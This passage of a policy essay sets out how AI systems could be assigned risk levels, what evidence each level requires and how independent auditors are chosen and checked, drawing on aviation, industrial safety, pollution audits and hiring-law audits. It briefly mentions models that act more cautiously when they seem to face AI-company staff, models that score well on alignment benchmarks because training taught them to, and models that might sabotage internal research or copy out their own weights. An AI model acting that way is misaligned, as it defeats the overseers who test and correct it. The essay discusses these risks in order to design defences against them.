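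Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain some time. They worry more that developers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, and could use them all at once if it was lifted or somebody broke it.

A model's loss is a weak basis for setting risk levels because it can't be translated into a particular danger. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in capability scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests tracking loss within one company's family of models before trying to compare companies. A standard could use loss in this way to trigger testing. If a newly pretrained model had a clearly lower loss than any the developer had tested before,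 the developer would have to run its capability tests before using the model, even internally.

Kaplan's proposal is similar. He would keep the loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

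### Dividing the burden

Each way of sorting misses something, so it makes sense to use them for different decisions. Computing power and pretraining loss are easy to measure early, so they can determine which developers have to run expensive capability tests. Those test results can then set the model's risk level. A product's risk level should depend on its use. Something like the carmakers' three scores could distinguish a triage tool that advises nurses from one that replaces them.

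The burden can then fall on whoever controls the risk. If an email company builds its spam filter on a frontier model, the model's developer must address the risk that the model could help someone attack a water plant. The email company must address the risk of lost messages, which justifies very little work. If the filter inherited the model's risk level, the company would have to pay for an assessment that costs thousands of times more than the filter's own risks justify.

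This arrangement still misses the medicine-design model, which is too small for the early triggers and has a harmless purpose. The only practical answer may be a short list of subjects, such as toxins and dangerous pathogens, for which developers must test models of any size, though the list would miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

Regulators also have to decide how to treat systems that nobody can classify. If appliedAI's sample were typical, treating every unclear system as high-risk would roughly triple the number of high-risk systems. By the Commission's estimate, each would cost €9,000 to €14,500. An established manufacturer may be able to afford that, but a start-up that first needs a quality-management system may not. A cheaper default is to make the provider write a page or two on who could be harmed, how badly, and how many people the system will affect, and to let the authority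 overrule the provider's conclusion. The provider would have to give the number of people affected per year, because a rate of one in 100,000 could still mean 150 injured patients.

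## What should a system at each risk level have to show?

A risk level is useful to developers only if it comes with a list of what they must show. Engineers in process plants, aviation and computer security have used such lists for decades, and the requirements increase with risk differently in each field.

### Three scales from other fields

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, has four safety integrity levels for protective functions, such as a valve that shuts before a tank overflows. Engineers choose the level by comparing how often an accident would happen without the function to how often they can tolerate one. Suppose a tank without the valve would overflow and catch fire once in ten years, and the engineers can tolerate one such fire in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail on no more than one demand in 500, which puts it at level 2.

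| Level | Permitted failures on demand | Permitted dangerous failures per hour, if it runs continuously | Demands without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 30,000 |

The last column applies the 3/n rule to the weaker limit of each band. Functions that run continuously are much harder to test, since even level 1 would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. For software, the standard therefore relies heavily on development methods and recommends more demanding ones at higher levels. The assessor must also be more independent of the project as the level rises. Another person may be enough at level 1, but level 4 calls for a separate organisation.

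These numbers don't transfer easily to AI. In the invented safety case, the triage tool's more cautious setting missed 14 of 540 urgent patients, or 2.6%. A protective device with that failure rate would be at level 1, the lowest. The nurses alone missed 7.4%, which would also be level 1. A rule that requires level 3 for ranking emergency patients would exclude both the nurses and the tool.

Under DO-178C, the main guidance for software in civil aircraft, software is assigned a level based on the worst effect a failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, but DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. For some objectives, the person who checks a piece of work can't be the person who wrote it.

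| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some passengers, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | A much smaller safety margin or a much busier crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

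The number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C. From B to A it rises by only two, but 12 more objectives need an independent check. Near the top of the scale, the added confidence in aviation comes largely from having other people check the same work.

Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision affects the result by itself. For example, if an alarm should sound when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the tests must show that it sounds when both conditions are true and stays silent when either one is false.

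The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. An independent laboratory evaluates the product at every level, but at higher levels it sees more of the product and has to imitate a more capable attacker. At EAL1, the laboratory tests the product against a description of its functions. At EAL4 it also gets the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must support the design with mathematical proof.

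The vendor chooses which security claims the laboratory evaluates, so a product can earn a high level for a modest claim. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 under a profile that assumed a well-managed group of users who weren't hostile. A buyer who looked only at the level could easily have thought the product would withstand determined attackers.

### What grows with the level

All three scales require more rigorous evidence as the stakes rise. Aviation and IEC 61508 also require assessors to be more independent, while the Common Criteria gives assessors more access, because they are already independent.

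More frequent checks can also raise the level. A valve may fail without anyone noticing until the next inspection. If it fails at a rate λ and engineers inspect it every T years, the chance that it is broken when needed is on average about λT/2. For a valve that fails once in 100 years, that chance is 0.5% with yearly inspections, which falls within level 2, and 0.04% with monthly inspections, which falls within level 3. The standard also has other requirements for level 3. The same reasoning applies to an AI system whose safeguards can fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's classifier did for eleven months.

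### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aviation's tests are designed for software whose important behaviour follows from decisions written in the code. A neural network runs nearly the same few lines of code for every input, and its learned numbers determine how the output varies. Ranking a single patient might execute almost every line in the triage tool, so its developer could report almost complete coverage while knowing very little about how the tool ranks everyone else.

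The older scales also assign a level to a defined function, such as shutting a valve. A frontier model has no such function, so nobody can list its failure conditions and give each one a letter. Aviation has decades of flight records to show whether its requirements were about right, but no comparable record shows that AI systems with more assurance evidence fail less often.

The last difference is that a frontier developer runs many systems at once. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the company. The auditor may examine the well-behaved public product while a riskier internal model with wider permissions goes unexamined. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat receives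 them in pieces from another program. And a company may protect its public service well but leave the model weights exposed.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to make clear which of these errors an audit can rule out. Each level gives auditors the access granted at the level below, plus more.

| Level | Time and access | Main methods | Can detect | Can't detect | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
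|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, word probabilities, some internal documents | Private capability tests, limited red teaming, a few interviews | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, safety cases, computing records, staff in several departments | Rerunning company tests, extensive red teaming, checking that customers get the audited model | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
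| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, research on model internals, review of decisions as they happen | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams and inspections at short notice | Hardware checks, tamper-evident records, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

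Higher levels also support stronger conclusions. In the paper's examples, an auditor at AAL-1 found no evidence in three weeks that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it had followed its own release rule. An AAL-3 auditor can say that computing records rule out a secret training run above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the conclusion has to hold even if the company tried to cheat, so Brundage and colleagues suggest this level for checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

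These levels indicate how much confidence to place in an audit of a company, not how risky a system is. A company with a favourable AAL-1 report may be more dangerous than one with a critical AAL-3 report, because the AAL-1 auditor had far less chance of finding problems.

### Has any audit reached AAL-2?

No published audit clearly met all of AAL-2's conditions by early December 2026, although one came close on a single subject.

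Most outside assessments look more like AAL-1. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through a programming interface, with the model's reasoning visible, as well as scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one staff interview. It relied mainly on this information from Anthropic, along with background data. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had deeper access to documents, including an unredacted sabotage risk report, but a document review doesn't amount to AAL-2.

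METR's eleven-week assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is the best candidate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access as "unprecedented". The access included measurements from both stages of training, the computing power used in each area, and benchmark scores for internal models. METR could therefore check one part of Anthropic's August risk report against the company's own data. Sixteen days earlier, however, Jurkovic and colleagues had reviewed the misalignment part of that report using only the report itself.

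AAL-2 covers the company's practices more broadly and calls for extensive red teaming, a check that customers get the audited model, and verification of most or all of the safety case. Brundage and colleagues also expect accredited auditors at this level, but *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reported in September that no standard yet defined a rigorous AI audit. Brundage and colleagues' forecast of early to mid-2026 was therefore a little optimistic. The gap may close soon, since Anthropic now gives METR employee-like access and is working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

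### Requirements for the four systems

The table below combines the scales above with the evidence on each kind of system. No standards body has published this table, and its numbers are illustrative. For the frontier model, "release" includes the first use inside the company.

| System | Safety requirements | Security requirements | Evidence | Who checks | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
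| Spam filter | Hides at most 10 of 10,000 legitimate messages; meets a limit on missed spam; lets users restore hidden mail | Ordinary software security; checks on the user reports it learns from | A test on recent mail; a count of complaints after release | Its maker | Missing either limit, or deleting mail for good |
| Support chatbot | Tells customers it is a machine; states the shop's real policies; passes people to staff | Can reach only the logged-in customer's records; staff approve large refunds | Leak tests with fictional customers; hostile requests to the access check; logs | Its maker and the retailer, plus an outside tester for the access check | One leaked record, or one hostile request that gets through |
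| Triage tool | Minimum sensitivity overall and in large patient groups; nurses catch enough misses; unranked patients go to a nurse | A verified version; resistance to altered records; a protected hospital network | A safety case with clinical evidence from similar hospitals | An independent assessor, then the hospital | A confidence bound below the minimum, or an unresolved serious hazard |
| Frontier model | Resists dangerous misuse; keeps to its authorised task; stops safely, including in internal use | Weights protected against the attackers named in the safety case; limits on agents' access | A company-wide safety case; tests with safeguards off; incident and computing records | An independent auditor at AAL-2 or above, and government testers | A dangerous ability without a tested safeguard, inadequate protection of the weights, or an unjustified refusal of access |

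The spam filter's row is short because the filter's mistakes do little harm and users can undo most of them. The row includes error limits because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can be misleading. It requires only a single test and the maker's own check, in line with the UK government's advice to use fewer assurance techniques for low-risk systems. On the earlier illustrative figures, an assessment of the filter is worth at most $2,500.

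A complaints route works only if users can see what the filter has hidden. Someone who never sees a job offer won't complain that it was filtered out. The filter should keep suspicious messages for, say, 30 days in a folder that users can open. A filter that deletes them immediately should fail the assessment, however accurate it is. This condition is a judgement and isn't taken from any standard.

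The filter's security deserves more attention than its safety, because it reads every message. An attacker who took over the filter might obtain a company's entire correspondence, including password-reset links. ISO/IEC 27001 covers the ordinary security controls, and ETSI's provisions on poisoned data apply to spammers' false reports. The difference between the filter's safety and security risks is a good reason to set the two kinds of duties separately, and to base the security duties on what the system can access.

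The AI Act requires the support chatbot to identify itself as a machine. The limit on its access combines ETSI's rule on permissions with David C's rule on privileges. A single leak blocks release because it breaks the firm's promise.

The retailer is a second party in ISO/IEC's terms, and it has good reason to care about leaks. It has less reason to care if the chatbot wrongly refuses refunds, because that saves it money. Legal liability can partly correct this. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. If retailers know they will have to pay for such mistakes, an independent assessment of every answer is probably unnecessary. An outside tester should still examine the access check, because one fault there could expose every customer's data.

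### Why the triage tool needs clinical evidence

A vendor's accuracy figures can be a poor guide to how a tool performs in a particular hospital. In 2021 Wong and colleagues, who were independent of the developer, published a test of a widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They used records from the University of Michigan's hospital, where the tool was running. The tool missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It also distinguished patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't much less accurately than its developer had reported.

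The first stage of clinical evidence can be a silent trial, in which the tool ranks every arriving patient but the nurses don't see the rankings. Doctors later compare the rankings with what happened to the patients. This puts nobody at risk, and it doesn't depend on the nurses' ratings, which spoiled the first test in the invented safety case. Because a silent trial can't show how nurses will react to the rankings, the hospital also needs a simulation, followed by live use on a few closely watched shifts.

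Measuring sensitivity in each patient group takes a lot of data. If the tool catches 97% of urgent patients in a group, showing that the true figure is above 95% requires roughly 500 urgent patients from that group. A hospital that sees 5,000 urgent patients a year, 12% of them over 85, would need about ten months to find 500 in that age group. For rarer groups, several hospitals would have to pool their records, or the assessor would have to accept a wider margin of error and tell the hospital so.

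Bisconti and Galisai would put a number like the minimum sensitivity in a sector profile. The fallback to a nurse follows the designs in ISO/IEC's TR 5469. The version check and the tests with altered records come from ETSI's provisions. Feakins and colleagues' account of established industries supports the safety case and the rule that an unresolved serious hazard blocks release. The independent assessor matches the EU's procedure for higher-risk medical devices. The hospital has to check again afterwards because its patients, staffing and software may differ from those in the trial.

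### Why scrutiny of the frontier model has to cover the whole company

An assessor who examined only the public version of a frontier model would miss much of the danger. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. The report also covers an unreleased model. The 2026 incidents happened during testing, so a check on the day of public release would have come too late.

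AAL-1 doesn't suit these risks because it focuses on one system and relies heavily on the company's own statements. AAL-2 includes other systems, computing records and staff from several departments. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for the most advanced developers. They suggest this could mean companies that in the past year had a system within three months of the state of the art. Its estimated cost of $1 million or more is small compared with the losses at stake.

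The requirements to resist misuse, stay within a task and stop safely are the testable ones from the discussion of safety properties. The security requirement follows RAND in specifying which attackers the developer must defend against. A developer that claims in its safety case that filters prevent misuse must also show which attackers couldn't steal the weights. Brundage and colleagues call for testing versions without safeguards to show how bad the outcome could be if the safeguards failed.

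Auditors should run some of these tests while posing as ordinary users. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, in which models adapted to who they appeared to be talking to and were more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effect was small on average, but an auditor working from a developer's account might see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

A company that refuses auditors access cannot release its system, because otherwise it could protect itself by hiding its worst evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. The company should be able to offer auditors another way to examine sensitive material, such as in a secure room on its premises.

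The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated July, instead defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a frontier model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. A $5 billion safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected damage. The British rule of gross disproportion would require that safeguard, but the bill's test wouldn't. The bill's test also lets large benefits for customers justify large risks for people who gain nothing from the model, so it shouldn't be the only condition for release.

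### Do fixed levels invite firms to aim just below the line?

In other areas of law, firms avoid crossing thresholds that trigger extra duties. French firms take on such duties when they reach 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found an unusual number of firms just below that size. An AI developer whose product is just risky enough to require clinical trials has a similar reason to change it so that it falls below the threshold.

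Regulators should sometimes welcome a firm changing its system to qualify for a lower risk level. If a firm removes its chatbot's power to issue refunds to avoid an outside test, customers face less risk. But some changes lower the level without reducing the danger. For example, a vendor might relabel its triage ranking as "advisory" even though nurses follow it 99% of the time. A standard can address this kind of relabelling by classifying the tool according to how often nurses actually override it.

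ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, lets engineers divide a level D requirement between two level B components, but only if they show that the two are sufficiently independent. If an AI developer splits a product into several lower-level parts, an assurance regime could require it to show the same about those parts.

Smaller steps between risk levels should give firms less reason to aim just below a boundary. Adding a safety margin around each boundary won't help much, because firms can aim just below the margin instead. In aviation, moving from level D to level C adds 36 objectives, which gives a developer a strong reason to argue that a failure is only an inconvenience. If each new power or use added only the requirement that dealt with it, a developer would gain less by staying below any one boundary. For example, a chatbot that began to issue refunds would need only one new test, of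 its access check.

### What if nobody can produce the evidence?

This objection is more serious for the frontier model. Cotra argues that researchers haven't yet agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable models will try to weaken human control or take over. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise. Because developers can't yet prove that a frontier model is safe, a standard that required proof would in effect ban it.

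Aviation faced a similar problem because testing cannot show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Level A requires the most rigorous work engineers know how to do, and aircraft designers add backup systems. A standard for frontier models could likewise require the best available evidence, but aviation's best methods have a long record of success, while those for frontier AI are new and largely untested. The standard would still have to specify what a developer should do about the remaining uncertainty.

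One response is to limit deployment. The developer could offer the model only to vetted customers, or withhold the tools that would make a failure serious. This reduces the possible harm while evidence accumulates, and the developer can relax the limits if that evidence is good. Limiting deployment works well against misuse by outsiders, but does much less about a model that might sabotage research inside the company or copy its own weights out, because the company's staff and agents would still be using it. Internal use would also need limits, such as narrower permissions and monitors that can block an action.

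Another approach is to accept the uncertainty and disclose it. As *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes, governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, and those that wait for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's law on frontier AI tries to ease this dilemma by making developers disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Cotra also supports disclosure, because nobody can develop safety standards from private judgements. But a warning doesn't make a model safer, and most of the people a catastrophe would affect never agreed to the risk. Confidentiality also limits what the public learns, as the redactions in METR's assessment showed.

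The remaining response is to wait. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety, so short delays are possible even in a competitive industry. A delay is worth its cost if

q × L > m × B

where q is the chance that the extra work finds and fixes a serious defect, L is the loss this avoids, m is the number of months, and B is the benefit lost each month. Suppose a three-month delay costs $2 billion a month and the possible loss is $1 trillion. Waiting makes sense if q is above 0.6%.

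If nobody knows how to look for the defect, q may be close to zero however long the developer waits. Rivals may also release similar models in the meantime, so one company's delay would prevent less of the loss. Waiting is most useful when the harm would be irreversible and a particular test or safeguard is within reach, and least useful when the developer stops work without starting the research that could settle the doubt.

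Disclosure should accompany either of the other two responses, because outsiders can't judge whether a limit or a delay is adequate without knowing what evidence is missing. If the main danger is misuse and the developer can withdraw access, limited deployment is usually better than a delay, because it produces evidence that waiting can't. If the first failure could be catastrophic, or could happen before the model leaves the company, the developer should delay even internal use. The standard should then name the evidence that would end the delay and set a date to review whether anyone can produce it.

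## Who should check the evidence, and what keeps the checkers honest?

Making a developer wait for better evidence achieves little if the developer also decides when the evidence is good enough. Someone else can decide instead, but the people who know a system best usually depend on its developer.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they know | Whom they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Nearly everything | The system, better than anyone | Their employer, for salaries and often shares |
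| Customers | The product in their own setting | Their own patients or shoppers, but little about models | The supplier, if they can't easily replace it |
| Private auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Audit methods and, in a few cases, how frontier models work | Clients or donors for money, developers for access |
| Accredited certification bodies | Records, staff and sites within the certificate's scope | How to audit an organisation against a standard | Clients for fees, an accreditation body for their status |
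| Government institutes | What the law or the developer lets them see | Model testing and, often, secret information about threats | Ministers for money, often developers for access |
| An industry body | Several developers' systems | A great deal, if members lend it experts | Its members |

The developer's staff have to do most of the checking, because nobody else could do it as quickly or in as much detail. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the frontier developers' own association, describes outside assessments as a complement to this work, for use "where appropriate", which the developer presumably decides. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, objecting that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

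The hospital has the strongest reason to find the triage tool's mistakes, but it may not be able to make the developer answer its questions. The European think tank interface points out that carmakers are usually big enough to demand certificates from their suppliers, whereas large AI companies often offer their models to start-ups and small firms on a "take it or leave it" basis.

Private auditors range from accountancy firms to non-profits such as METR. A non-profit that takes no fee from a developer may still need the developer's permission to test unreleased models. A member of the AI safety group Redwood Research, commenting on the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but wouldn't threaten the group's existence. Losing them would do more harm to an evaluator that mainly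 tests unreleased models.

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, so it can publish an awkward result without losing a client. But it still depends on the developer for access, which *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* puts first among the conditions for good testing. Without OpenAI's cooperation, AISI could hardly have tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

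### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for false reports. But these plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently skipping measurements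 and inventing the results.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
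- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The half whose readings best matched the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found only 41% within it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be complying.

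The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform than under the old system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The researchers' explanation is that plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

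The result for pollution is less secure than the result for honesty. Several plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11. They give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. The first three changes were introduced together, so the researchers can't separate their effects. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and auditors' reported readings jumped when it started, which suggests it helped. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

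### How well would the reform work for AI?

Repeat checks don't have to be frequent to deter cheating. If engineers have a one-in-five chance of rechecking each report, and an auditor files ten false ones, there is about an 89% chance that they will recheck at least one of them. Some AI tests suit this method even better than pollution measurements do. The median repeat visit in Gujarat came ten days after the audit, by which time the plant's emissions might have changed, but a second assessor can run the same version of the triage tool on the same 500 patient records and should get almost the same result.

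Having a second team repeat an auditor's work is a less useful check for red teaming, because two teams can disagree without either being careless or biased. The Gujarat auditors also knew how to measure pollution but had been paid too little to do it. An AI auditor may be honest and still not know how to detect a hidden flaw, and better incentives won't fix that quickly.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. A country could probably find enough competent assessors for hiring tools or support chatbots, but perhaps only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client, as it would with a frontier developer.

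The regulator in Gujarat was also known to enforce pollution limits. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants. If an authority cannot stop the sale of a triage tool, the reports it receives might become much more honest without the tools improving.

### The certified breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial rather than medical-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received its implants by the time they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

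The implants had a safety certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) explains that PIP itself appointed the certifier to audit its quality system. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV Rheinland has maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves.

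Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that the manufacturer wasn't using medical-grade silicone (Taylor Wessing, 2017). The German appeal court rejected her claim, partly because TÜV Rheinland had carried out regular, announced inspections. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. According to its statement, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, one court held it partly liable to some plaintiffs because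 of signs it could have acted on from September 2006. TÜV Rheinland disputes this.

The inspections had a serious design fault, whatever the certifier should have noticed. A manufacturer that knows the date of a visit can hide the wrong silicone, and an auditor of procedures may never examine the product. The EU's newer medical device law therefore requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, which would apply to the triage tool if it needs a notified body. An auditor could test a frontier model unannounced by using the public service from an ordinary account. The developer's computing bills would be the counterpart of PIP's invoices and might reveal an undisclosed large training run.

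### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 had the opposite problem. It required outside audits of the product itself but made them easy to avoid. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example because the employer gives the tool's score more weight than anything else, and the employer decides whether it does. Of 26 employers who answered the researchers'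 questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. An outsider can't distinguish an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law, which the paper calls "null compliance".

The published results also look too good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 50% of the men and 35% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

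The law gives employers a reason not to publish their results. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a bad result can keep using the tool, but publishing the result could help a rejected applicant sue. An employer that doesn't publish risks a fine only if somebody shows that the law applies to it.

The city seldom tried to show this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of how the city enforced the law. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. DLA Piper advises employers and may gain work from their concern about enforcement,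 but the city agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The total number of audits did grow, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 by early November 2024. That is still a small number for a city of New York's size, though nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

New York required auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but that rule couldn't help when the employer decided whether to hire an auditor at all. A law requiring assessment of triage software should therefore apply to developers based on a criterion outsiders can check, such as whether they sell software that ranks emergency patients. It should also require each developer to register its product, even if the developer claims an exemption. All results should go to an authority, whether or not the developer publishes them.

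### What should an assessor have to promise, and what should it receive?

Some requirements are simple enough to apply to any outside assessment, including the retailer's test of its chatbot. Assessors should disclose their financial interests, recent jobs and pending job offers, and those of their close relatives. They shouldn't have helped design what they are assessing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the same points about commercial ties and design work, and recommends accreditation as a further check on assessors' competence and impartiality. She heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule requiring accreditation would bring her company business. Still, she fairly criticizes the White House's September accord with AI companies for calling for independent assessors without defining independence.

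The fee should be the same whatever the assessor finds, but a fixed fee doesn't remove the pressure to please the client. Suppose an audit pays $300,000 and the assessor expects four more contracts of the same size if the client is happy. A harsh report could cost the assessor $1.2 million in future work, even though it would still be paid in full for this audit.

For a high-risk system, somebody other than the developer should therefore choose the assessor. For each triage tool, a health authority could pick an assessor at random from a list and pay it from a fund to which all the developers contribute. For a frontier model, the list may be too short for random selection to make much difference. The authority could instead appoint an auditor for, say, four years, and the developer would have no power to end the contract early or renew it.

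The assessor also needs a legal right of access, so that the developer can't punish a bad report by refusing access next time. This right should include access to people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none. He also warned that auditors who work in a company's offices and go to its staff drinks will find it harder to criticise the people they befriend there. One answer is to replace the on-site auditors every year or two and have colleagues who have never worked there review their conclusions. Replacing them would lose some of the knowledge that makes on-site auditors useful.

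Freedom to publish is harder to define, because some of what an auditor learns is dangerous to reveal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company would redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards replied that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Proprietary material is the doubtful category, because almost anything about a frontier model could count as proprietary. The auditor should at least be free to state what the company removed and how much it matters, as METR did with its assessment of Anthropic's research, and to send the full report to a public authority.

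Finally, someone has to check the auditors. A second team can repeat a random sample of their tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal for secretly changing something and checking whether the monitor reports it. This method would suit AI systems well. An authority could have a developer plant a fault in a copy of the triage tool, such as a tendency to rank women with chest pain too low, and give the copy to several assessors. Those who missed the fault would need more training or lose their place on the list. The authority needs checking too, as the 17 possible problems in New York showed.

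### How far do the new schemes go?

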